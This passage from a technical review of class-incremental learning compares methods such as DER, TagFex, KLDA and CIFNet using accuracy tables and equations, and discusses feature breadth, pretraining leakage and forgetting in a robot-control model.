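*Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against this. Its method stores no images, penalises changes to the features and assigns each test image to the nearest class mean. The paper compares versions of the method with and without rotation classes on CIFAR-100, starting with 50 classes and adding ten further tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all classes seen so far.

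| Version | First task | 1 further task | 5 further tasks | 10 further tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | 79.1 | 74.3 | 59.8 | 48.8 |
| With rotation | 79.3 | 73.6 | 63.2 | 54.1 |

The two networks were almost equally accurate after the first task. The one with rotation was slightly worse after the second but finished more than five points ahead. Higher initial accuracy therefore can't explain the gain, but a first task can produce better features without producing higher accuracy, as the account predicts. The growing advantage also fits another benefit that Zhu and colleagues expected, which is that training has to change the features less if they already suit new classes.

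Huang and colleagues also tried blended classes in place of rotation. Their complete method averaged 65.9% accuracy over all stages with rotation and 65.7% with blending. The network has to learn very different things under the two techniques, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on orientation itself. It could come from having more distinctions to learn, or from a regularising effect that both techniques share. Joint training averaged 75.8%, about ten points higher than either.

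### What training cannot anticipate

An extra training objective can't specifically target the distinctions that future classes will require, because those classes are still unknown. Suppose two networks first learn cats and dogs, with the same images, extra objective and random seed. One will next learn cows and horses, and the other lynxes and wolves. The two networks are identical after the first task, although one will need features for paws and hooves and the other for the tufts on a lynx's ears. A network could learn features broad enough for both sequences, but its limited size prevents it from representing every possible distinction equally well.

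A training objective can fail to teach the features a later task needs. In the example of the red squares and blue circles, the network first learns to tell red squares from blue squares. Rotating a centred square by 90 degrees produces the same image, so a network trained to predict the rotation has four labels for identical images. Blending a red square with a blue one gives a purple square. Both techniques produce only squares, so neither trains the network to tell squares from circles.

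Knowledge of the subject can make it easier to guess what later tasks will contain. Swapping entity markers works for relations because many of them differ in direction, so a later task may well contain the reverse of a relation already learned. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their extra classes suit only relation extraction. Zhu and colleagues considered adding real classes from other datasets instead of blending images, but noted that nobody knows which datasets to use.

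Results with narrower first tasks suggest that invented classes are a limited substitute for real ones. PASS++ extends PASS with harder stand-ins for old classes and combines predictions from all four orientations of a test image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues compared it with PODNet and DER, both of which store old images. DER also adds a new feature extractor for each task. The figures are final accuracies in per cent.

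| Division of the classes | PASS++ | PODNet | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half first, then 5 further tasks | 63.7 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| 5 equal tasks | 48.8 | 49.8 | 65.9 |

PASS++ ranked first when the initial task had 50 real classes and last when it had 20. Rotation turned those 20 classes into 80, but this didn't make up for the 30 missing real classes. The methods also differ in how they store and protect old knowledge, which affects the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the size of the initial task mattered much less. PASS++ scored 1.2 points below DER when the initial task had half of the classes, and 2.6 points below when all tasks were the same size.

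## Does giving each task its own features solve the problem?

A network can add a new feature extractor for each task and leave the old ones unchanged, rather than trying to make one extractor's features broad enough for later classes. If the network still confuses old classes with new ones, feature forgetting isn't the reason. Such expanding networks are therefore a good test of whether narrow features do harm by themselves.

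### A new extractor for every task

Yan, Xie and He (2021), in *DER*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, dynamically expandable representation. When task $t$ arrives, DER freezes all existing extractors and adds a new one, $f_t$, which starts as a copy of the previous one. It then joins the outputs of all the extractors into one long feature vector:

$$u_t(x) = [f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_t(x)].$$

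A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so after ten tasks the joined vector has 5,120.

DER trains in two stages. In the first, it trains the new extractor $f_t$ and the head on the new images and a replay buffer. It also trains an auxiliary classifier, which receives only the output of $f_t$ and has one label for each new class and a single label, "old", for all earlier classes. DER adds this classifier's loss to the ordinary one. If the new task is to tell cows from horses, the new extractor also has to distinguish both from stored images of cats and dogs, so hooves become a useful feature to learn. In the second stage, DER freezes all the extractors and trains a new head on equal numbers of images per class, which reduces task-recency bias.

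Adding an extractor can't remove information. If $Z_1$ are the old features and $Z_2$ the new ones, the chain rule gives

$$I(Z_1,Z_2;Y) = I(Z_1;Y) + I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1),$$

and the last term is never negative. Yan and colleagues checked this by retraining the head on all the data seen so far and scoring each task's images against that task's classes only. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, DER's accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 1.4 points as new tasks arrived. For five methods with a single extractor, it fell by 3 to 16 points.

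DER also learns features that help with the full set of classes. In Kim and Han's ImageNet experiment, its probe accuracy on all 1,000 classes rose after every new group.

### What remains when nothing is forgotten

DER still falls short of joint training, and the gap is larger when each task has fewer classes. The table shows Yan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, as percentage accuracy averaged over all stages.

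| Tasks | Classes per task | DER | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 76.80 | 80.40 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 75.36 | 80.41 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 74.09 | 81.49 | 7.40 |
| 50 | 2 | 72.41 | 81.74 | 9.33 |

We would expect this if narrow tasks produce narrow features, since an extractor that mainly has to separate two classes needs few features. But the head also becomes harder to train. With 50 tasks, the joined vector has 25,600 features, and the head has to learn which ones matter from about 20 stored images per old class. A probe trained on all the data for all 100 classes could distinguish between the two explanations, but Yan and colleagues' probe only chose among the classes of one task.

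Removing the auxiliary classifier provides more direct evidence. It lowered final accuracy after ten tasks from 65.3% to 63.1%. Both versions kept every old feature, so the difference comes from what the new extractors learned. Some of that difference may be unrelated to old classes, because the auxiliary classifier also forces each new extractor to separate its own classes without help from the earlier ones.

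*Resolving Task Confusion in Dynamic Expansion Architectures for Class Incremental Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that the most common error expanding networks made on CIFAR-100 was to mistake old classes for new ones. Weight aligning, combined with a module that emphasises the most relevant features, greatly reduced these errors but increased confusion between classes from different tasks. Correcting the head thus exposed a weakness in the features. When the head no longer assigns an image of a cat to the newest task, it may label the image "cow" instead if the features don't separate cats from cows.

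### Apples, pears, berries and grapes

*Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes such confusion to feature collision, in which features learned separately for different tasks respond to the same cue. In its example, task 1 contains red apples and green pears, and task 2 contains red berries and green grapes. Colour is enough to separate the classes within each task, so both extractors may learn only colour. If they do, a red apple and a red berry produce the same joined vector, and the head cannot distinguish them.

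The chain-rule term $I(Z_2;Y \mid Z_1)$ is zero because the second extractor repeats what the first provides. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, the same limit as for the squares and circles, even though the network now has two extractors.

Unlike the squares, apples and pears differ in shape as well as colour. Shape is therefore a redundant cue in task 1, and gradient starvation could keep the network from learning it.

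Stored images should help, because colour can't distinguish a new berry from an old apple. Zheng and colleagues argue that a small buffer is too unbalanced to teach this well. As evidence, they measured how similar DER's extractors are, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each extractor, CKA takes the dot products between the feature vectors of every pair of images and puts them in a matrix. After centring the matrices $K$ and $L$ of two extractors, it computes

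$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert\, \lVert L \rVert},$$

where $\langle K,L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if both extractors treat the same images as similar, even if their features point in different directions. On images from the first task, DER's extractors had an average CKA of about 0.35, with values from 0.27 to 0.48.

It is hard to say whether 0.35 is too high. Two good extractors should agree to some extent about which images are alike, and CKA doesn't show whether that agreement comes from a shortcut such as colour or from something useful.

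### Borrowing features from a label-free model

Zheng and colleagues' method, TagFex, adds a model that learns without labels to DER. Self-supervised training in a single network can conflict with classification, so TagFex keeps this model separate and passes on what it learns in three steps:

1. **Learning without labels.** The separate model trains with SimCLR, which pushes different images apart in feature space. Colour alone won't separate two red apples, so the model has a reason to learn other cues. In later tasks, it must also be possible to predict the model's previous features from its current ones, which discourages it from losing them.
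2. **Merging.** An attention layer combines the new extractor's features with those of the label-free model, and an extra classifier learns the current classes from the result. The attention layer computes
$$O = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K_s, K_f]^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_s, V_f],$$
where the queries $Q$ come from the new extractor, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from both the new extractor ($s$) and the label-free model ($f$), and $d$ sets the scale. Each position in the new extractor's feature map can thus draw on whichever features are most relevant.
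3. **Transfer.** A distillation loss pulls the ordinary head's probabilities for the current classes towards those of the extra classifier. This changes the new extractor too. At test time, the network uses only the ordinary extractors and head.

The last step transfers limited information. Suppose the extra classifier gives a red berry a 99% probability of being a berry. The ordinary head can match this answer using colour alone, so the transfer doesn't require the new extractor to learn shape. The transfer helps only where other cues affect the probabilities, for instance if a berry shaped like a grape gets 80% instead of 99%.

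The transfer still makes a large difference in practice. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, in per cent.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| DER | 64.4 |
| Label-free model and merging, no transfer | 64.5 |
| With transfer, but without preserving the label-free model's earlier features | 65.9 |
| Full TagFex | 68.2 |

More than half of the gain depends on the label-free model keeping what it learned from earlier tasks. That model trained on all the images of the old classes when they were available, whereas the new extractor trains on only a few of them. The label-free model may therefore partly make up for the missing co-observation, although the full sets of old and new images are still never available together.

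TagFex lowered the average CKA between extractors to about 0.2 and outperformed DER on every dataset tested. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Division of the classes | DER | TagFex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 tasks of 10 | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50, then 5 tasks of 10 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 tasks of 10 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50, then 5 tasks of 10 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
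| ImageNet | 10 tasks of 100 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| CUB-200 | 100, then 5 tasks of 20 | 52.9 | 54.4 |

The extra model takes up about as much memory as 300 ImageNet photographs, but that doesn't explain the gain. With 300 more stored images, DER's average accuracy on ImageNet-100 in ten tasks was 77.6%, compared with 79.3% for TagFex. Stronger augmentation could explain part of the gain. TagFex trains its label-free model on heavily altered images, and Mittal and colleagues got an improvement of more than five points in a single network from heavy augmentation alone. The results also don't show that lower similarity caused the higher accuracy, since an extractor that produced random noise would have a very low CKA with the others.

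### Are different features enough?

Some methods directly train a new task's features to differ from old ones. *Dynamic expansion orthogonal network for class-incremental learning* (2026), for example, adds a penalty that keeps the new features perpendicular to the old ones.

Zhang, Chu and Li (2026), in *Causally Sufficient and Necessary Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that giving each task its own features doesn't go far enough. Suppose task 1 is to tell wolves from cats, and the first extractor learns only the shape of their ears. Task 2 is to tell dogs from lynxes. A dog's ears resemble a wolf's, so a second extractor that has to differ from the first may learn only the eyes. The two extractors differ, but each still relies on a single shortcut, and neither has learned much about what a wolf or a dog looks like.

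Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this example on ImageNet, with wolves and cats first, then huskies and lynxes. In an ordinary expanding network, the two extractors had low similarity, measured by CKA, in nearly all layers. With their method, similarity was high in the early layers and low in the deep ones. They take this to mean that the extractors now share general features of wolves and dogs while still separating the tasks. But early layers are often similar whatever the classes are, so high similarity there doesn't establish that the features describe whole animals.

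Huang and colleagues trained each new extractor to reproduce the old extractors' features on stored images, which makes the extractors more alike. This reduced both kinds of confusion, so their results also suggest that similarity isn't harmful in itself.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Zhang and colleagues want features that are both sufficient and necessary for the correct answer. A feature is sufficient if supplying it would make a wrong answer right, and necessary if changing it would make a right answer wrong. Slit pupils are sufficient to tell a cat from a dog, but not necessary if the muzzle is also enough to tell them apart. Fur may be necessary for recognising a cat, but it isn't sufficient, because dogs have it too.

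The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) combines the two. For features $c$ and an altered version $\bar{c}$, it is the probability that the network would answer correctly with $c$ and incorrectly with $\bar{c}$. If the alteration never corrects a mistake, this equals the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{PNS} = P(Y=y \mid do(c)) - P(Y=y \mid do(\bar{c})),$$

where $do(c)$ means setting the features to $c$. A network that is right on 90% of images with the real features and on 25% with the altered ones has a PNS of 0.65.

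The altered features are called counterfactuals, and the method makes two kinds. For the first, it moves the feature vector of a cat in the direction that most increases the loss, which makes the network more likely to answer "dog", while a penalty keeps the change small. The second kind simulates a collision. A small network $g$ tries to predict the new extractor's features from those of the old extractors, and the method moves the new features towards this prediction:

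$$\bar{c} = c - \beta\, \nabla_c \lVert c - g(f_{\text{old}}(x)) \rVert^2 = c - 2\beta\,\big(c - g(f_{\text{old}}(x))\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the features move a tenth of the way. Training then penalises wrong answers when the network uses the real features and right answers when it uses the altered ones, so the network has to rely on whatever the old extractors can't predict. In the fruit example, the old extractors can predict colour, so training pushes the new extractor to learn shape.

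A later version of the paper guides the changes towards a particular competing class and penalises altered features that lie far from real examples of that class. On CIFAR-100, 78% of these altered features were classified as the intended class, compared with 53% for a standard method of attacking classifiers.

Both versions alter feature vectors, not images, so if an extractor doesn't represent paws, neither version can show what would happen if the paws were different. The first kind of counterfactual also gives a network trained on red and blue squares no reason to learn shape, because the network needs images from another task for that.

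### How much does the regulariser help?

The original version, from March 2026, added the regulariser to several expanding networks. The table shows the gain in final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Division of the classes | Added to DER | Added to TagFex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 tasks of 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50, then 5 tasks of 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 tasks of 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
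| ImageNet-100 | 50, then 5 tasks of 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 10 tasks of 100 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| CUB-200 | 100, then 5 tasks of 20 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The gains are largest on CUB-200, whose bird species look very similar. This fits the idea that collisions matter most between similar classes. The regulariser also improves TagFex, so it adds something that more varied features did not. However, TagFex's features alone improved DER more than the regulariser did everywhere except on CUB-200.

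In these experiments, the regularised networks trained for about 100 more passes through each task's data than the originals, which could account for some of the improvement. The later version kept the number of passes equal and still reported gains, including 2.2 points for DER on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and 4.0 on CUB-200.

The two versions differ on which part of the regulariser improves accuracy. DER alone averages 75.4% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Adding only the counterfactuals from within a task gave 75.3% in the first version and 76.3% in the second. Adding only the simulated collisions, introduced late in training, gave 75.3% in the second version. Adding both gave 77.1%. So on this dataset, separating new features from old ones helped only when the network also learned more about the classes within each task, as Zhang and colleagues argue. In the other three settings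 they tested, the simulated collisions helped a little by themselves.

They also built a collision into CUB-200 by replacing the backgrounds of the bird photographs with forest, grassland or water. Each class had one usual background, which appeared in 90% of its training images, and classes from different tasks shared the same three backgrounds. This recreates the fruit example, with background in place of colour. At the end of training, they tested the networks on each class with its usual background and with the other two.

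| Network | Usual background (%) | Other backgrounds (%) | Old birds labelled as new, other backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 57.5 | 48.6 | 18.5 |
| DER with regulariser | 59.2 | 53.5 | 15.1 |

DER clearly relied on the background, and the regulariser reduced this reliance by about a third. The last column is the closest measure of collision, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for the other backgrounds. Without the same figure for the usual backgrounds, we can't tell how many of these errors came from shared backgrounds and how many from similar-looking species.

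In another test, covering the five parts of each bird that most influenced the network's answer left DER with 33% of its original accuracy and the regularised version with 46%. This supports the claim that the regularised features draw on more of the bird.

### What the extra extractors cost

*Grow, Assess, Compress* (Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that DER, with a ResNet-18 for every task, has 111.7 million weights after ten tasks and 223.4 million after twenty. A single ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. Every test image also has to pass through every extractor, as *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) points out, so a prediction after twenty tasks takes about twenty times as much computation as with a single extractor.

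Yan and colleagues reduced the model's size by learning which channels of each new extractor could be removed. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, this cut the average number of weights from 61.6 million to 5.0 million, less than half the number in one full ResNet-18, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points. Most of each extractor was evidently unnecessary for its task. On the full ImageNet dataset, pruning lowered final accuracy by 1.5 points. The regulariser used for pruning mainly adds training time, about 26% on average.

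Another option is to merge extractors. *FOSTER* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) adds a module for each task, then uses distillation to compress the network back into a single extractor. Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues merge only when the effective rank of the existing features suggests the extractor still has room for more features. They compared the approaches on ImageNet-100.

| Method | Weights after 10 tasks (millions) | Final accuracy (%) | Weights after 20 tasks (millions) | Final accuracy (%) |
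|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | 11.2 | 60.8 | 11.2 | 51.4 |
| Selective merging | 78.2 | 66.8 | 134.0 | 64.9 |
| DER | 111.7 | 67.0 | 223.4 | 64.6 |

Merging after every task lowers accuracy by about 6 points with ten tasks and 13 with twenty. Each merge retrains the features, so they are no longer protected from forgetting. Selective merging avoids most of this drop but still needs a much larger network than FOSTER. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) instead limits growth by sharing a frozen base across all tasks and adding a small layer for each one.

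The memory used by extra extractors could instead hold more images. On CIFAR-100, Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues used a smaller extractor, which takes up as much space as 603 images. When every method had the same total memory, iCaRL could store 13,466 images over twenty tasks and reached 61.4%, while DER stored 2,000 and reached 56.9%. With ten tasks, DER was slightly ahead, at 60.5% against 59.1%. Extra extractors compare better when the images are larger, and on ImageNet-100 DER led iCaRL by 7.6 points with ten tasks and 4.8 with twenty. Storing more images gives the network more contrasts between old and new classes, which frozen extractors can't provide.

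DER and TagFex need some stored images, both to train the head and to teach each new extractor what distinguishes its classes from earlier ones. The regulariser also needs stored images to simulate collisions, and Zhang and colleagues list this need as a limitation. Without stored images of apples, nothing in training pushes an extractor for berries and grapes to learn features other than colour, however well the network has preserved its old features.

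## Does a broadly pretrained model avoid the problem?

In most of the image experiments so far, the networks started from random weights, so they had to learn their features from the tasks. A pretrained model already has features learned from a much larger and more varied dataset. If that dataset included many kinds of animals, the model probably has features for paws, hooves and slit pupils before it starts its first task, telling cats from dogs.

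Pretraining can provide broad features in advance, which makes it practical to freeze the feature extractor. Frozen features can't be forgotten, and only the head has to change. Kim and Han's frozen ImageNet extractor showed that this can work well if the features are broad enough.

Pretraining usually includes cats and cows in the same training run, which class-incremental learning rules out. A frozen pretrained model therefore doesn't have to learn features in sequence, so a good result with such a model doesn't show how a network could do so.

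### A head made of averages

*Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models* (Momeni, Mazumder and Liu, 2025) describes KLDA, a head that needs no gradient training or stored examples. KLDA improves on the nearest-average classifier, which treats every direction in feature space as equally informative.

Suppose one feature measures background brightness and another distinguishes paws from hooves. Within each class, brightness has a variance of 4 and the paw feature has a variance of 0.04. Cats average (1, 1) and cows average (3, 0). A cat on a bright background has the features (3, 0.9), which are closer to the cow average, so the nearest-average classifier labels it a cow.

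Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical statistical method, corrects for this. It stores the average $\mu_m$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within classes and is the same for all of them. The score of class $m$ is $w_m \cdot f(x) + b_m$, with

$$w_m = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_m, \qquad b_m = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_m^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_m.$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the influence of features that vary a lot within classes. The cat on the bright background now scores 10.6 as a cat and 1.1 as a cow. All classes contribute to $\Sigma$, so dogs and horses also help show that brightness is unreliable.

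LDA can only draw flat boundaries between classes. KLDA therefore first maps the features to a longer vector,

$$z(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big(\cos(\omega_1 \cdot f(x) + \beta_1),\, \dots,\, \cos(\omega_D \cdot f(x) + \beta_D)\big).$$

The vectors $\omega_i$ come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $1/\sigma$, and the angles $\beta_i$ are random. Both stay fixed after the start, and $D$ is 5,000. The dot product of two such vectors approximates a similarity measure called the radial basis function kernel:

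$$z(x) \cdot z(x') \approx e^{-\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.14 at twice that distance. A flat boundary between the new vectors can correspond to a curved one between the original features. KLDA computes the averages and the covariance from $z(x)$ and predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_m \big(w_m \cdot z(x) + b_m\big).$$

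### Why the order of the classes doesn't matter

When a class with $n_m$ examples arrives after $N$ earlier ones, KLDA computes the new average and updates the covariance:

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{N}{N+n_m}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{N+n_m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m} (z_i - \mu_m)(z_i - \mu_m)^\top.$$

The first term restores the total spread of all earlier classes, and the second adds that of the new one, so the order of the classes doesn't affect the result. For example, with a single feature, the squared deviations might add up to 2 for class A, which has two examples, and 10 for class B, which has four. If A comes first, the variance is 1 after A and 1/3 + 10/6 = 2 after B. If B comes first, it is 2.5 after B and 10/6 + 2/6 = 2 after A.

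With the same random vectors and angles, the final head is identical to one built from all the classes at once, because each class average depends only on that class and no later step changes it. However, the method needs all the examples of a class to arrive together.

Momeni and colleagues write that KLDA removes the problem of separating classes from different tasks because each class has its own Gaussian distribution, but this is true only if the features distinguish the classes. If the features encoded only colour, for example, KLDA could not tell red squares from red circles.

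### How close does KLDA come to joint training?

Momeni and colleagues tested the method on four text datasets with BART, a pretrained language model. Three of them contain requests to a digital assistant or a bank, which the model sorts by intent. The fourth, DBpedia, contains Wikipedia articles. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. No method stored old examples. Joint training fine-tuned all of BART on all classes together.

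| Method | CLINC (150 classes) | Banking (77) | DBpedia (70) | HWU (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 42.1 | 31.8 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Frozen, nearest average | 83.6 | 71.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Frozen, LDA | 93.7 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 86.4 |
| Frozen, KLDA | 95.9 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 87.3 |
| Frozen, five KLDA heads | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Joint training | 95.3 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 88.6 |

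Most of the improvement over nearest averages comes from the shared covariance, which adds 10 to 18 points. The kernel adds 0.7 to 3.1 points. Averaging the predictions of five heads with different random vectors beats joint training on three of the four datasets, so joint training isn't an upper limit here. CLINC has fewer than 70 training examples per class, and fine-tuning a whole language model on so few may work less well than fitting a simple head.

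Matching joint training doesn't prove that the features are good enough, because both methods start from the same pretrained model. With MiniLM, a smaller language model, the five KLDA heads scored 86.8% on DBpedia and joint training 87.4%. With BERT, they scored 95.4% and 95.0%. Both methods therefore scored about eight points lower when they started from the weaker pretrained model.

For images, Momeni and colleagues used DINOv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained on unlabeled images. With the larger of two versions, KLDA reached 88.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.3% for joint training. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 83.2% and 86.4%. KLDA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about twice what Subedi's replay method reached when trained from random weights, although the networks also differ in size and design.

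On CLINC, the KLDA head took about 10 seconds to train, compared with about four minutes for joint training. The head stores about 29.5 million numbers, 25 million of them for the covariance matrix, while BART itself has 139.5 million weights.

### CIFNet and the missing old classes

Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero (2025), in *CIFNet*, also freeze the extractor and compute the head directly, but they use ridge regression. In simplified form, the weights for class $c$ are

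$$w_c = \Big(\sum_i f(x_i) f(x_i)^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_i r_i\, f(x_i),$$

where the target $r_i$ is positive for images of class $c$ and negative for all others, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. This is the exact solution to the regression problem, so there is no learning rate to choose and no gradual training. Both sums can grow as new images arrive, without access to earlier ones.

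The solution is exact only for the images in the sums. When cows and horses arrive, the data for the new "cow" output contain no cats, so that output may give cats a high score. CIFNet therefore keeps 2,000 feature vectors from old classes and uses them as negative examples for the new outputs. It gives them extra weight because there are far more new images than stored vectors. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, removing the stored vectors lowered final accuracy from 59.6% to 24.7%, and removing only the extra weight lowered it to 37.6%. Freezing the features keeps them from shifting towards the current task, but the head is still biased towards new classes.

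CIFNet corrects this in only one direction. It freezes the weights for old classes, so if cows are added after cats, the "cat" output is never trained to give cows a low score. Unlike KLDA's head, CIFNet's head can therefore depend on the order in which classes are added.

Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero compared CIFNet with ACIL and DS-AL, two related methods that first expand the features with a random projection and don't need stored examples. They also included TagFex, which started from a pretrained network but kept training it. CORe50 consists of video frames of 50 objects, recorded in 11 sessions. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with ten classes per task.

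| Method | Features | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TagFex | keep changing | 69.3 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| ACIL | frozen | 67.1 | 88.5 | 83.7 |
| DS-AL | frozen | 67.4 | 88.8 | 83.6 |
| CIFNet | frozen | 59.6 | 81.0 | 77.5 |

On two of the three datasets, every frozen method beats TagFex. CIFNet does worse than the other frozen methods, which Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero attribute mainly to its smaller feature space. Its locked weights may also contribute. But CIFNet's accuracy declines steadily even over 50 tasks, while ACIL and DS-AL sometimes lose about 20 points after one task and then recover. On CIFAR-100, CIFNet used about a nineteenth as much energy as TagFex.

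### Prompts and adapters

Other methods leave the pretrained weights alone but add a few trainable ones. A prompt is a set of learned vectors that a transformer processes together with the words or image patches. A low-rank adapter adds a correction to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights, a correction of rank 16 needs 24,576 trainable weights, about 4% of the original number.

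If each task has its own prompt or adapter, training on cows and horses doesn't change the one for cats and dogs. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) explains that this prevents forgetting when the task is known at test time, because the system can switch on the right module. When the task is unknown, the system must first identify it to choose a module. If it uses the cats and dogs module on an image of a cow, the resulting features may not suit the image.

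In Momeni and colleagues' text experiments, a prompt method called L2P scored only 24% to 31%, lower than ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets. Freezing the main weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the added parts will work together. The result may not apply to prompt methods in general, because L2P was designed for Vision Transformers, where Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero call the accuracy of such methods compelling.

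### When the pretrained features don't fit

KLDA can be less accurate if the pretrained features don't suit the field. Momeni and colleagues suggest first adapting the model to a large dataset from that field.

Pretraining on more classes doesn't necessarily solve this. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) compared networks pretrained on cars, birds, products or clothing with networks that also trained on ImageNet classes. Increasing the number of classes helped in most cases. But networks trained only on a particular subject did best on that subject, even compared with those that also trained on a broad sample of ImageNet classes. Broad pretraining is evidently most useful when it includes the kind of distinction that the later task needs.

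General features may fall short when classes differ only in fine details. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* (2025) tested a method that learns new classes from its own confident predictions, using datasets of car models, aircraft and pet breeds. Starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was too general to pick up subtle differences. This evidence is indirect, since pretraining may also have affected the labels the method assigned to new images.

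KLDA's results on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, suggest the opposite. With frozen DINOv2 features, KLDA scored 87.45% and joint training scored 87.47%. With a smaller version of DINOv2, both scored about 82%. Broad pretraining can therefore preserve quite fine distinctions, but how well it does so depends on the model.

### Has the model seen the test classes before?

Some pretrained models do well partly because they have already learned the benchmark's classes. A model trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes has already been trained to tell apart all the classes in ImageNet-100. Splitting those 100 classes into tasks then tests whether the head can be updated, but hardly tests whether the features suit new classes. Momeni and colleagues call this a serious information leak in many published results.

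They therefore use models pretrained without labels, as do Dopico-Castro and Fontenla-Romero. This removes the leaked labels, but the pretraining images can still include the benchmark's classes or even its photographs. A model that has learned to tell such images apart may need only a simple head to classify them.

Neither study measures how much this overlap contributes. In the table of frozen methods, DS-AL beat TagFex by 15.5 points on ImageNet-100 but trailed it by 1.9 on CIFAR-100, as we might expect if familiar images favoured frozen features. But its biggest lead, 31.1 points, was on CORe50, whose classes are individual objects filmed for that dataset, so overlap is unlikely to be the only reason frozen features do well. Network size could also explain the CIFAR-100 result, since the networks used there had only 0.46 million weights, compared with 11.2 million on ImageNet-100.

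### What returns when the features are trained

Pretraining doesn't protect features from later training. Fine-tuning BART in sequence on CLINC gave 42.1% accuracy, while LDA on the same model's original features reached 93.7%. The original features therefore already separated the classes well, but without a linear probe of the fine-tuned features, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the classification head rather than from changes to the features.

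Of the usual protections against forgetting, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on CLINC to only 45.7%, and distillation lowered it to 36.3%. VAG, the best method that trained the model, generates the names of classes and limits how much training affects words that the current task doesn't use. It reached 76.4%, below the 83.6% achieved with simple averages of frozen features.

### Robots that remember only the original scene

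A test that is too narrow can miss forgetting in a fine-tuned model. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, November 2026) examined Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. Earlier work had found that such models forget almost nothing if they replay a few old examples.

Ruiz and colleagues trained Pi0 on four groups of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Within each group, Pi0 learned the tasks one after another, with 1,000 stored frames from each earlier task. They then repeated the tests with changes to the background, lighting, camera angle, arrangement of objects, starting position of the robot, wording of the instructions or sensor noise. The table shows the average fall in a task's success rate after Pi0 learned it, in percentage points. A negative number means the success rate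 rose.

| Group of tasks | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

Performance in the original scenes hardly changed, but in altered scenes it often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks. The smaller loss in the last row doesn't indicate robustness, because Pi0 failed at nearly all the earlier tasks in that group when the scene changed, so it must have started from a lower success rate.

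This matches the pattern in image classifiers, where training mainly preserves what is needed for the available data. The replay buffer contained only original scenes, so nothing in it trained Pi0 to handle a new camera angle. Ruiz and colleagues also cite ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark on which models pretrained on more diverse data lost more of their robustness when fine-tuned.

The internal changes were greatest in the layers that combine images with language and those that produce actions. The vision encoder was comparatively stable, even though all its weights were trainable. The language and action parts drifted even though they were trained through low-rank adapters, which have few trainable weights.

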